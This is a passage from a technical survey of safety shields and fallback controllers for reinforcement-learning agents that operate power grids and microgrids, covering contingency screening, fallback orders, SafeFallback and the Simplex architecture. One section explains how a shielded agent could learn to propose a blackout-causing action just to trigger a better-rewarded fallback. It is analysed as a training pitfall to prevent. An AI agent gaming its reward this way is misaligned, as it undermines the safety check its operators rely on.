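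Once the factors are known, each new flow takes one multiplication and one addition. A topology action changes the factors, but a program doesn't have to recompute them from scratch. *Unified algebraic deviation of distribution factors in linear power flow* (van Dijk, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2024) derives the factors for outages and for splitting or merging busbars from the same matrix algebra, including several changes at once. Westerbeck and colleagues' DC solver, which runs on graphics processors, can evaluate tens of thousands of candidate layouts per second.

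The factors are fast to compute because they rely on the DC approximation, but this also makes them miss voltage problems. Rahman and colleagues add that the factors cannot accurately capture losses or breaches of limits on apparent power, which combines real and reactive power. *Real-Time Contingency Analysis with Corrective Transmission Switching* (Li, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid. When demand was light, one line was producing reactive power, which left the area over a second line. When the second line failed in the simulation, the reactive power could no longer leave, and the voltage rose too high. Switching off the first line solved the problem, but a DC calculation would not have shown the high voltage or how to fix it.

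The usual compromise is to screen outages in DC and confirm in AC. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021) describes it as common practice for engineers to check all the outages with distribution factors, then solve the AC power flow for the few that look dangerous. Westerbeck and colleagues do something similar with layouts, requiring an AC study to confirm each one before an operator sees it. The screening is the weak point because an outage that causes only a voltage problem looks harmless in DC and may never reach the AC stage.

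Titz, Witthaut and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* by linearising the AC equations around a solution for the intact grid. Each distribution factor becomes a small matrix that covers voltage as well as angle. The program inverts the matrix for the whole grid once, and each line outage then needs only a small correction. The results were much closer to full AC solutions than those of the DC approximation. The method is still an approximation around one operating point, however, and Rahman and colleagues warn that linearised AC models lose accuracy after a topology change or a large shift in conditions.

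Rahman and colleagues' method uses a neural network that has learned to solve the AC power flow for the intact grid. They represent an outage as a change in the power entering the grid at the two ends of the lost line. The size of that change depends on the unknown voltages, so the method guesses them, runs the neural network, and repeats with the improved estimate. On a 118-bus grid it needed only a few rounds. They also derive conditions under which the process must settle on an answer, and these conditions held for every outage tested, but the answer is only as accurate as the neural network.

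### The same test in control rooms

Control rooms run the outage test as part of what is called real-time contingency analysis. A contingency is the loss of a piece of equipment. The analysis starts from the present state of the grid, which software called a state estimator reconstructs from incomplete and noisy measurements. The program then removes each listed piece of equipment from the simulated grid in turn, solves a power flow, and ranks the outages by severity.

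Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024) report in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* that North American standards require an assessment every 30 minutes and that most utilities run one every five minutes. For a region as large as the western United States, the list of outages to test can exceed 9,000. It includes losses of lines, generators and transformers, and of some pairs that are likely to fail together, such as two lines on the same towers. The program labels an outage "harmful" if it would push equipment above its rating or voltage outside its limits.

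This analysis covers the grid in its current state, but a shield has to repeat it for every candidate action. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that PJM, the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, tested about 6,000 outages a minute using full AC power flow calculations. At that rate, a shield with the same outage list could check one action per minute.

Human operators have the same problem and handle it by trying very few actions. Under ISO-NE's *CROP.34007 Contingency Analysis* (2024), the procedure for the New England grid, the operator models a troublesome outage in a study copy of the grid, adjusts generation or switches equipment, and solves the model again, repeating if necessary.

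Anderson and colleagues write that operators treat a power flow that does not converge as a possible voltage collapse and usually call an engineer, who works out whether the danger is real or the model is wrong. If a shield must return a result within seconds, there is no time for an engineer to check, so some of its vetoes will be false alarms.

Automated checks that use contingency analysis share its limits. The analysis calculates the state of the grid after a disturbance has settled, and assumes that the grid does settle. But the loss of a large generator can set off power swings that split the grid. The analysis also generally assumes that overloaded equipment stays in service, so it can show that an outage would start a cascade but not how far the cascade would spread.

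### When every action fails

On a stressed grid, a strict outage test may reject every action. At 5 MW per step, the generators in the triangle need 14 steps, or 70 minutes, to get from 150 MW down to 80 MW. The grid would still violate the N-1 rule after each of the first 13 steps, so the test would prevent the recovery, just as the absolute test did.

The test therefore has to be relaxed at some point, and designers differ on when. Suppose action A leaves the highest loading at 0.92, rising to 1.90 after the worst outage, and action B leaves it at 0.96, rising to 1.05. De Jong and colleagues' agent picks B. Hassouna and colleagues' agent stops using the outage results once every action's worst case reaches 1, so it picks A for its lower loading before any outage. B seems the better choice because it adds only 0.04 to the current loading, and the worst outage would cause a mild overload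 instead of a severe one.

Westerbeck and colleagues do not treat the outage test as a hard limit. Their program proposes layouts for the hours ahead, and planners then use redispatch to remove any remaining overloads. An agent that acts in real time has no such later stage unless its designer builds one.

Control rooms also relax the test by allowing for what operators can do after the fault. ISO-NE gives equipment a normal limit and two higher emergency limits. Operators must act in advance if an outage would push the flow above the higher emergency limit. If the flow would exceed only the lower emergency limit, they may wait for the outage to happen before acting, provided they could bring the flow back down within 15 minutes.

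Suppose each line in the triangle has emergency limits at 110% and 125% of its normal limit. With 100 MW crossing the grid, losing line 1–3 would load the other path to 125%. Getting back to 110% would mean cutting the transfer to 88 MW, which takes three shifts of 5 MW, or 15 minutes. The operator can therefore run the grid at 100 MW instead of 80 and avoid 20 MW of redispatch as long as no line fails, but if line 1–3 does fail, all three shifts have to work.

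## What is done when the proposed action fails

After vetoing an action, the shield has to choose a replacement, and any replacement can also fail. Some replacements cost nothing and need no preparation. Others need a list of tested actions, or generators that can change their output at short notice.

### Do-nothing

The do-nothing action is always legal and free, but it leaves an existing overload in place. It is safe only if the predicted loading ρ̂(∅) is at most 1, and that prediction depends on the forecast as well as the present loading.

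Suppose 140 MW is crossing the triangle of three buses, so that line 1–3 carries 93.3 MW and ρ is 0.98. Demand at bus 3 is rising by 2 MW per step. The do-nothing action passes the check for the next step, with ρ just under 1, but in the step after that the line carries 96 MW and is overloaded.

Doing nothing after a veto can also lead to more vetoes. A neural network that always picks its highest-scored action gives the same output for the same input. If the shield vetoes that action and leaves the grid alone, the grid will be almost the same five minutes later, so the network will probably propose the same action and the check will reject it again. An overloaded line can disconnect after two or three vetoes in a row.

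### The agent's next choice

If the neural network scores every action, the shield can test them from the highest score down until one passes. Lehna and colleagues do this in their hybrid agent, which combines a learned agent with rules. Each attempt requires one simulation.

Results from an earlier stage of the same design suggest that lower-ranked actions are worth trying after a veto, because the network often ranks a good action slightly below its first choice. Before reinforcement learning began, the designers trained the network to imitate a rule-based agent that simulates 208 actions and takes the one with the lowest loading. The network's first choice matched the rule-based agent's only about 37% of the time, but the matching action was among its top 20 in 92% of cases.

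Trying the network's next-ranked actions can fail for the same reason as its first proposal. If the network proposed a bad action because the grid's state was unlike anything in its training, the rest of its ranking may be poor too. The list may also contain no action that passes the simulation check, so the search needs a limit.

### A search over a curated list

In a greedy search, the shield simulates every action on a short list and carries out the one that gives the lowest loading, so it does not depend on the network. Someone has to prepare the list. A team at Huawei chose the 208 actions by running a program through the training scenarios. Whenever the highest loading passed 0.925, the program simulated every possible regrouping, carried out the best one and recorded it. The team kept the actions that came up most often, 146 from ordinary runs and 62 from runs in which the program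 also disconnected lines.

The rule-based agent first simulates a set of 62 actions and tries another 146 only if none of the first set is good enough. At 11 milliseconds per simulation, trying all 208 would take about 2.3 seconds.

A list made this way contains actions that worked often, but an unusual fault may need one that worked only once. The search also doesn't account for an action's later effects. Because of the cooldown, an action that lowers ρ slightly now can rule out a better one at the same substation ten minutes later.

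### Expert rules

Marot and colleagues report that all the leading teams in 2020 used a few simple rules alongside their learned agents. The most common rule is to reconnect a line as soon as its waiting time ends. This carries no penalty and usually helps, because it gives the power another path. Reconnecting a line on a real grid takes longer than the rule suggests. Lehna and colleagues note that after a forced disconnection, a line needs an inspection before it can return to service, which is why the wait in the simulator is long.

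A second rule is to open a persistently overloaded line before the protection system trips it. In the competition, the agent can reconnect a line after three steps if it opened the line itself, but must wait 12 steps if protection tripped it. Lehna and colleagues call this difference an imbalance in the game mechanics. Opening the line moves its flow to the neighbouring lines just as a trip would, so the rule helps only if the line is certain to trip anyway and the neighbouring lines can carry the extra flow. The rule never helps in the triangle, because line 1–3 becomes overloaded only when more than 142.5 MW is crossing the grid, and the path through bus 2 can carry only 80 MW.

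Another common rule returns the grid to the reference topology when loading is low. Its main purpose is to restore a familiar layout after an overload, before the next emergency. But the altered layout may be the reason the loading is low. For example, a split substation might be keeping the highest ρ at 0.75, and merging it again might raise that to 0.95. A rule based only on the present loading would merge the substation, and the agent would have to split it again once the cooldown ended. Lehna and colleagues' agent avoids this by simulating both the current layout and the return to the reference topology when the highest ρ is below 0.8, then picking the better one.

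### Redispatch and curtailment

Redispatch needs one generator that can reduce its output and another, in the right place, that can raise its own. In the triangle, moving generation from bus 1 to bus 2 relieves line 1–3 only half as much as moving it to bus 3.

Curtailment means limiting a wind or solar farm's output to less than the weather would allow. It relieves an overload only if the farm's power is contributing to it, and another source has to make up the missing energy.

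Both cost money, so agents tend to use them only after cheaper options have failed. But Marot and colleagues think redispatch was probably necessary in the hardest scenarios. Four of the top five teams on the robustness track combined redispatch with topology actions.

Redispatch can also be too slow. If the generators in the triangle can shift 5 MW per step, three steps take 10 MW off line 1–3, enough to clear an overload of up to about ρ = 1.1. At higher loadings, the line may trip while the generators are still adjusting.

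### Checking the fallback as well

Simulating only the learned agent's proposals and trusting the rules is risky, because a rule can overload a healthy grid. Suppose line 1–2 in the triangle is out of service. Generators at buses 1 and 2 send 90 MW and 78 MW to customers at bus 3, each over its own direct line. Line 2–3 has a limit of 80 MW, so its ρ is 0.975. When the waiting time ends, the reconnection rule puts line 1–2 back in service. Then 4 MW flows across it from bus 1 to bus 2, and line 2–3 has to carry 82 MW, which raises its ρ to 1.025. A shield that did not simulate the reconnection would miss this overload.

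A fallback can also be illegal, for example during a cooldown, and the shield may then record a remedy that never reached the grid.

A fallback action can itself be unsafe. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) tested controllers for a home with a battery and an electric car. The fallback puts the battery in self-consumption mode, using stored solar power within the home, and charges the car as fast as it can. Charging at the maximum setting could overload the home's grid connection and trip the main circuit breaker, so the fallback's charging power also passes through the safety layer.

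### The order of the options

Agents differ in the details, but most try cheap options before expensive ones. The order below follows Lehna and colleagues' hybrid agent in its thresholds and its use of the ranked list. It also simulates reconnections, which their agent makes automatically, and adds redispatch as a later resort:

1. If a disconnected line's waiting time has ended, simulate reconnecting it, and do so if no overload results.
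2. If the highest ρ is below 0.8 and some substations are not in the reference topology, simulate returning each one. Carry out the best return if it beats the current layout.
3. If the highest ρ is below 0.9, do nothing.
4. Otherwise, simulate the learned agent's top-ranked actions in order and carry out the first that passes.
5. If none passes, simulate the rest of the curated list and carry out the best action that passes.
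6. If there is still no solution, simulate redispatch and curtailment, alone and together with the best topology action.
7. If everything fails, carry out whichever option has the lowest simulated loading, with do-nothing among the candidates.

In step 7, the shield no longer strictly protects the grid, because it carries out an action that failed the check. This is still better than giving up, because an overloaded line takes a few steps to trip, and in that time demand may fall or a cooldown may end.

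If every simulation ends in a blackout, all the loadings are infinite and the agent cannot rank the options. Doing nothing is then defensible, since the forecast may be wrong or the solver may have failed for numerical reasons. In a real control room, the shield can also raise an alarm, and operators can cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Cutting off customers would end the scenario for a competition agent.

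### RTE's expert system

A shield can also hand the whole problem to a program that contains no learned agent. RTE published an expert system for topology actions in 2018 and later released it as open-source software called ExpertOp4Grid. It needs no training. Given an overloaded line, it works as follows:

1. Simulate the grid without the overloaded line, and map where the line's flow would go.
2. Search the map for patterns that experts associate with a remedy, to find substations where a regrouping could send power along less loaded paths.
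3. Rank the substations and their possible regroupings.
4. Simulate the top-ranked regroupings and score each one from 0 to 4.

The scores, as ExpertOp4Grid defines them, are:

| Score | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 4 | all overloads disappear |
| 3 | only the overload in question disappears |
| 2 | the overload in question shrinks |
| 1 | the overload in question disappears, but others get worse |
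| 0 | the action fails |

The documentation gives the example of an overload on the line between substations 4 and 5 of the 14-substation grid. One regrouping at substation 4 divides the flow before it reaches the line, which clears the overload and scores 4. Another clears the overload but causes one on a different line, so it scores 1.

The scale ranks an action that only reduces a line's overload above one that relieves the line but overloads another. This is usually sensible, but under the competition's rules the second action can be better. A line that is still slightly overloaded trips on schedule, while a newly overloaded line starts its own count from zero, which gives the agent about ten more minutes.

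The expert system accepts only one overloaded line at a time, although a fault on a busy grid can overload several, and it considers only the current time step. On the 2020 robustness track, Lehna and colleagues measured a mean score of 26.5 for the expert system, against 0 for do-nothing and 38.4 for the greedy search over a list of 208 actions. It is therefore a much better fallback than doing nothing, but a weaker one than a good list. Its main advantage over a list is that it works out a remedy for the current overload, so nobody has to search thousands of scenarios beforehand.

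A newer tool, *ExpertOp4Grid Recommender*, builds on the same principles to find remedies for the loss of a line. It simulates the outage, maps the resulting overloads and uses rules based on operators' experience to narrow the possible actions.

### A rule as the fallback in energy management

The most detailed study of a rule-based fallback comes from smaller energy systems, which supply heat as well as electricity. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) simulates a site with a wind turbine, solar panels, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a battery, a heat store and a combined heat and power (CHP) unit, which burns gas to produce heat and electricity. Every 15 minutes, the learned agent chooses set-points (target outputs) for the equipment it controls.

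The researchers assumed a grid connection large enough to cover any electrical imbalance, so the check needs no power flow. It tests whether heat production will match demand to within a tolerance of 15%, using models that predict each unit's heat output from its set-point. If the proposed set-points fail, a method the paper calls SafeFallback discards all of them and applies a fixed rule:

- If heat demand is below the CHP unit's minimum of 0.5 MW, the boiler supplies all of it.
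- If demand is between 0.5 and 1 MW, the CHP unit supplies all of it.
- If demand is above 1 MW, the CHP unit runs at full output and the boiler supplies the rest.

Even this simple rule can set the boiler to an output it cannot produce. For a demand of 1.1 MW, the rule sets the boiler to 0.1 MW, but the boiler cannot run below 0.2 MW. Switching it off or running it at its minimum leaves an error of 0.1 MW, or 9% of demand, which is acceptable only because the tolerance is wide.

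Ceusters and colleagues compared SafeFallback with two other methods. GiveSafe has no fallback rule and makes the agent choose again until its set-points satisfy the constraints. OptLayer, an earlier method, moves the proposed set-points to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. The performance score combines energy cost and heat mismatch, which is the total error in heat supply as a share of demand. An agent trained without a shield scores 100%.

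| Method | Performance before training | Performance after training | Mismatch before training | Mismatch after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

SafeFallback starts strong because most of an untrained agent's proposals fail the check, so the rule usually acts instead. The follow-up study by Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, confirms this. The rule alone scored 97.2%, and an untrained agent with SafeFallback scored 95.3%. The combination scored slightly lower because some of the agent's random set-points passed the check but were wasteful. After training, it reached 102.8%, only 5.6 percentage points above the rule alone.

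OptLayer did slightly better after training because it keeps most of the agent's proposal. If the proposed set-points produce a little too much heat, OptLayer trims them, while SafeFallback discards them. But when a proposal is very bad, the nearest acceptable set-points are often poor too. The follow-up study therefore combines the methods, correcting proposals that narrowly fail and using SafeFallback's rule for those that are far off. This raised performance before training from 86.1% for OptLayer alone to 92.4%. Performance after training barely changed (103.2%, against 103.4%).

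Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, also correct unsafe actions instead of replacing them. Their constraints account for a microgrid losing its connection to the main grid. Other microgrid designs hand over to a conventional controller such as droop control, which adjusts each generator's output according to the local frequency. Correction suits redispatch, where an output of 47 MW can become 45 MW, but not topology actions, because there is nothing halfway between two ways of grouping the equipment at a substation.

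### What the agent learns behind a shield

If the shield is in place during training, it also affects what the agent learns. Reinforcement learning uses records of experience, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After a veto, the record could show either the action the agent proposed or the one the shield carried out.

Suppose the agent proposes action A, which would black out the grid, and the shield replaces it with a redispatch that earns a reward of 5. The best safe action on the agent's own list would have earned 4.5. If the training record pairs A with the reward of 5, A appears better than the safe action, and the agent learns to propose A to trigger the redispatch. If the record shows only the redispatch, it is accurate but omits A, so nothing discourages the agent from proposing A again.

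SafeFallback stores one record that pairs the fallback action with the reward it earned, and another that pairs the proposed action with the same reward minus a fixed penalty, which Ceusters and colleagues set at 1. In the example, A is now worth 4, so the agent prefers the safe action, which is worth 4.5.

This works only if the penalty is high enough. If the best safe action earned 3.5, the agent would go back to proposing A. Whatever the penalty, the agent never experiences the blackout that A would cause, so it learns only that A is somewhat worse than the fallback. An agent trained this way needs the shield for as long as it operates, and it has little caution of its own when the check makes a mistake.

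The agent also adapts to the check's tolerance. In the table, SafeFallback's heat mismatch rose from 7.0% to 10.1% during training because producing less heat saves money, so the agent learned to run closer to the limit. Inaccurate constraints can have the opposite effect. In the follow-up study, Ceusters and colleagues found that false vetoes, which each added cost, made some agents act more cautiously than necessary.

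Replacing actions also slows learning, because the agent finds out less about its own choices. In the follow-up study, the other shielded agents overtook SafeFallback after about 5,000 steps, or less than two months of simulated operation.

Whether an agent can learn from the fallback's actions also depends on its learning algorithm. As van der Sar and colleagues explain, off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, but on-policy algorithms learn from the actions of the policy they are improving. Ceusters and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, so they could add the fallback rule's actions to the training records. Many grid agents use PPO, which is on-policy, and training it on the fallback's actions as if they were the agent's own would distort its updates.

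Lehna and colleagues avoid most of these problems by adding the search down the ranked list only after training. During training, the agent can cause blackouts and receive the low rewards that follow. It still acts only when the highest ρ exceeds 0.9, but the training program adds up the rewards from the steps between decisions so that the agent learns from them too.

Training without the full shield is reasonable in Grid2Op, where a blackout harms nobody. Ceusters and colleagues wanted a method that could also learn on a working site, where every trial has to be safe. The shield has to prevent the agent's worst mistakes on such a site, so the agent cannot learn from them.

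## Switching to a conventional controller and back

The shields described so far replace one action at a time, so after a veto the learned agent stays in charge and proposes another action five minutes later. The Simplex architecture instead gives control to a conventional controller until conditions are good enough for the agent to take over again. The design has a proof of safety, which the competition agents lack, and the proof shows what a fallback has to provide.

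### Three components

In a Simplex system for a power grid, the learned agent is the advanced controller, which nobody has verified. The baseline controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but its designers have proved that, from a known set of starting states, it keeps the system safe. The decision module monitors the system's state and the advanced controller's proposed action, and decides which controller runs the grid.

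Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to upgrade controllers while the systems were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The old controller stayed ready to take over if the new one misbehaved.

The same arrangement suits a neural network as the advanced controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which the baseline controller and the decision module are responsible for safety, and the advanced controller only for performance. If the network is badly trained, or an attacker manipulates it, the baseline takes over more often and performance drops. The system stays safe, but only if the baseline, the model the decision module uses and the measurements are all sound.

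### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. This is stricter than requiring only that the system be safe now.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small rover that drives among obstacles and must stay at least 20 cm from each one. Its baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs 20 cm to stop. The designers add 1 cm for gaps between its sensors, so at full speed a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 41 cm away. At 30 cm, the rover is still outside the 20 cm limit, but it can no longer stop before crossing it.

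The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the rule precisely. Let x be the present state, u the proposed action and η the control period, which is the time until the next decision. The baseline must take over if either of these is true:

- The action could bring the system into an unsafe state at some point during the period.
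- The action could leave the system in an unrecoverable state at the end of the period.

This is the forward switching condition. The first part is needed because a system can enter an unsafe state and leave it before the next decision. The second part catches actions that do no immediate harm but prevent a later return to a safe state.

The rule keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state. If the condition is false, the proposed action goes ahead, nothing unsafe happens during the period, and the system ends the period in another recoverable state, so the same argument applies to the next period. If the condition is true, the baseline takes over at once and can keep the system safe indefinitely, by the definition of a recoverable state. This proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works.

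The decision module may also switch when there is no real danger. This reduces performance, but the proof still holds, so designers can use an approximate condition as long as it never misses a necessary switch.

### Deriving the switch from a barrier certificate

Damare and colleagues apply the architecture to a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The learned agent controls the voltage of the inverter, which converts the panels' direct current to alternating current. The safety rule is that this voltage must stay within 3% of its reference value of 0.48 kV.

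The baseline is a droop controller, a standard type in power systems. In simplified form, it changes the voltage v at the rate

dv/dt = v⁰ − v + k (Q* − Q)

where v⁰ is the nominal voltage, Q the inverter's reactive power, Q* the target for that power, and k a constant. The term v⁰ − v pulls the voltage back towards its nominal value whenever it drifts. This built-in tendency to return is what makes a proof possible.

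For the proof, the researchers construct a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else. While the baseline is in control, h must also satisfy

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so a system that starts with h above zero cannot cross into the unsafe region. Every state with h > 0 is therefore recoverable. The researchers found h by starting from a small region that they could prove safe and enlarging it step by step with an optimisation program. The result is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, depending on how many energy sources are connected.

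At each step, the decision module predicts the value of h one period ahead if the learned agent's action goes through. It uses a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the present value of h and its rates of change:

ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + ḣη + ḧη²/2 + …

The expansion stops after a few terms, so the prediction has an error. Taylor's theorem gives an upper bound on that error, λ(u), and the module switches to the baseline if

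ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

The error bound is valid only inside the admissible region, which the designers define by setting a range of operating values for each variable. The state must therefore stay inside this region until the next decision. To ensure this, the researchers calculate the most that each variable could rise or fall in one period and move the region's limits inwards by those amounts. If the present state is outside this smaller region, the module switches to the baseline regardless of the prediction for h.

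A one-variable example shows the calculation. Let x be the voltage's deviation from its reference in percent, with a limit of 3, and let h = 9 − x². If the learned agent's action raises x by 0.1 per period, the first-order prediction of h after one period is h − 0.2x, which is exactly 0.01 too high.

| Deviation x | h now | Predicted h minus error bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 1.71 | 1.16 | agent keeps control |
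| 2.8% | 1.16 | 0.59 | agent keeps control |
| 2.9% | 0.59 | 0.00 | baseline takes over |

One more period under the agent's control would have brought the voltage to its limit. If the admissible region runs from −5% to 5%, the shrunken upper limit for this action is 4.9%, so the second test does not affect the outcome here.

This method takes much less computation than the main alternative, which calculates every state the system could reach within the period. The module only has to evaluate a polynomial, and it must do so within 3.2 milliseconds.

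### Handing control back

If the baseline returned control as soon as the forward condition became false, the agent might trigger the condition again in the next period, and the two controllers would alternate. Damare and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition for the return. The baseline hands back control when

h(x) ≥ m · η · |ḣ(x)|

and the state is inside an admissible region shrunk by m periods' worth of movement instead of one. The first part means that h, at its present rate of change, would take at least m periods to reach zero.

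In the toy example, suppose the baseline is reducing the deviation x at a rate of a tenth of its value per period. Control returns once x has fallen to about 2.37% with m = 3, or about 2.24% with m = 4, both well below the 2.9% at which the baseline took over. Because the formula uses the absolute rate of change, a fast recovery delays the return just as a fast deterioration would.

The complete decision logic has three cases:

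1. If the learned agent has control and the forward condition is true, the baseline takes over.
2. If the baseline has control and the return condition is true, the agent takes over.
3. Otherwise, the controller that has control keeps it.

This logic has a small gap because, in the second case, the module does not test the action that the agent is about to take. Phan and colleagues require the return condition to rule out the forward condition, which would make the test unnecessary. But Damare and colleagues' condition is a heuristic that makes an immediate forward switch unlikely without ruling it out. The module could in principle allow a drastic action that the agent proposed in its first period back in control. Testing the forward condition before returning control would close the gap with almost no extra work.

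### Tests on a simulated microgrid

The researchers tested the system on RTDS, an industry-standard real-time simulator, in three configurations: solar panels connected to the main grid, solar panels and a diesel generator disconnected from it, and the second configuration with a discharging battery added.

The first test checked whether the module switches too early. The researchers replaced the learned agent with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, and ran it 100 times on the first configuration. On average the module switched after 127.4 periods, about three periods (nine milliseconds) before the voltage would have crossed its limit at 130.2. A more cautious switching condition would have given up more of the agent's performance.

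The trained neural network was worth keeping because it was faster than the droop controller in all three configurations. Starting from the same 100 states, it brought the voltage close to its reference in 67.5 milliseconds on average in the first configuration, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller. The decision module did not intervene in these runs, so they don't show how well it protects the microgrid.

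To test the protection, the researchers attacked the network. An algorithm searched for small changes to the state that would make the network choose a dangerous action. From 100,000 initial states it found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in the three configurations. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the decision module in place. In every case control later returned to the network. The average number of periods that the baseline stayed in control depended on m:

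| Configuration | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Solar and diesel, islanded | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, islanded | 8 | 14 | 19 |

The safety claim rests on the proof. The nineteen cases, which would be weak evidence on their own, mainly show that the implementation behaves as the proof predicts. However, the experiment did not meet all of the proof's assumptions. The researchers derived h from a simplified model whose voltages differed from the simulator's by 0.04% to 0.12% on average. The network also ran on a computer outside the simulator, and the round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, so each action arrived one period late. The margin was evidently large enough to cover both the model error and the delay. A later version of the work, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate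 and Hybrid Dynamics*, allows for an approximate model, provided that its error has a known bound.

### Retraining while the baseline is in control

In the original Simplex architecture, once the baseline controller had taken over, the advanced controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. This made sense for software with a bug, since the bug would still be there when the controller was turned back on. A neural network can learn from its mistakes, and Phan and colleagues designed Neural Simplex to make use of this.

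There are two proposed rules for returning control to the network. The decision module can simulate the network controlling the system for a number of steps and return control if the forward condition is false at every step. Alternatively, it can wait until the state is far enough from the switching boundary. The rover uses the second rule. When it is moving at full speed, the baseline takes over if an obstacle is about 41 cm away. The baseline gives control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away.

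While the baseline is driving, the network runs in shadow mode. It continues to propose actions, but they run only in a simulation and not on the rover. The training program uses the simulated results to update the network, with a large penalty for any action that would have triggered the forward condition.

The baseline had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs with the rover. The researchers then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after, and it reached its target in 865 runs before and 970 after. After the first 20,000 of about 71,000 retraining updates, the average reward was slightly worse than at the start. But the full retraining helped more than continuing the original training for three million more samples, probably because it concentrated on the situations that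 the rover actually got into.

Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training networks to balance an inverted pendulum. In one, the baseline's action replaced each unrecoverable proposal, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad proposal with a penalty attached. When tested without any protection, the networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while the networks trained with penalties never did. This agrees with the reasoning behind the penalty in SafeFallback, the rule-based method for multi-energy sites, and the effect is far larger than any measured for that method.

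Damare and colleagues added retraining to the microgrid and ran it on the 19 attack cases. With m = 3 or 4, the retrained networks handled all the attacks that had defeated the original networks. With m = 2, the baseline was in control for less time, which left fewer steps for retraining, and some attacks still worked. The researchers tested the networks on the same cases they had used for retraining, so the networks corrected known mistakes, but a new search might have found others.

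### Transmission-grid agents reverse the default

Agents for transmission grids use the same layout differently. A shield like Malik's vetoes single actions without handing control to another controller, so it needs no condition for returning control to the agent.

Most of these programs also run the learned agent only when the highest loading passes an activation threshold (ρ_act). *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* calls this switch a gate and sets the threshold at 0.95. According to van der Sar and colleagues, a team in the 2019 competition introduced the idea as a "warning flag", and later agents have used thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0, with an average of 0.93. Some agents compare the threshold with the current loading, and others with the loading a simulation predicts for the next step if nothing changes.

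This is the opposite of the Simplex arrangement:

| | Simplex | Typical transmission-grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Well within limits | learned agent acts | do-nothing |
| Close to a limit | verified baseline takes over | learned agent takes over |
| After a rejected action | baseline keeps control until the return condition holds | another action for one step, then the agent proposes again |
| Grounds for trusting the fallback | a proof | a simulation, or experience |

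A Simplex system runs its unverified component when mistakes are easiest to correct, whereas a transmission grid runs the agent when they are hardest to correct. This is still reasonable, because doing nothing is harmless on a quiet grid but does not relieve an overloaded one. Activating the agent only above a loading threshold also makes training easier, since the agent does not have to learn to leave a healthy grid alone.

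The gate uses the same threshold for switching in both directions and has no equivalent of the m-step delay. This matters less than it would in a microgrid, because switching to do-nothing leaves the agent's last layout in place. The rule that returns the grid to its reference topology does undo the agent's work, so designers have added delays to it. Van der Sar and colleagues found one agent whose code sets a minimum time between returns. The centrally coordinated controller returns the grid to its reference topology only between 3 and 6 a.m., when demand is low, and only if every line stays below 90% of its limit in simulation.

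### The threshold experiment

Van der Sar and colleagues measured how much the threshold matters. They trained agents with PPO on the 14-substation grid at four thresholds, using five random seeds for each, and then tested every agent at all four. The agents had a rule for reconnecting lines, but no simulation check on their regroupings. Each test episode lasted four weeks. Without an opponent, the agents completed these shares of the episodes:

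| Threshold in training | Tested at 0.80 | Tested at 0.90 | Tested at 0.95 | Tested at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 56.8% | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| 0.90 | 10.8% | 46.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 42.4% | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| 0.99 | 2.4% | 32.0% | 73.8% | 92.6% |

Agents trained and tested at 0.99 completed 92.6% of episodes, against 13.0% for those trained and tested at 0.80. Comparisons within each row are more informative because the neural networks stay the same. Networks trained at 0.80 rose from 13.0% to 60.6% when the program consulted them less often, and those trained at 0.99 fell from 92.6% to 2.4% when it consulted them earlier.

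The do-nothing policy alone completed no episodes, so the networks' actions helped near the limit. At moderate loadings, however, they did more harm than good. The agents with a threshold of 0.80 still did not catch up in a further experiment in which all agents trained for equally long. In the original experiment, every agent had the same number of decisions to learn from, and agents with a low threshold use theirs up in less simulated time, so too little training could have explained the weak results at 0.80.

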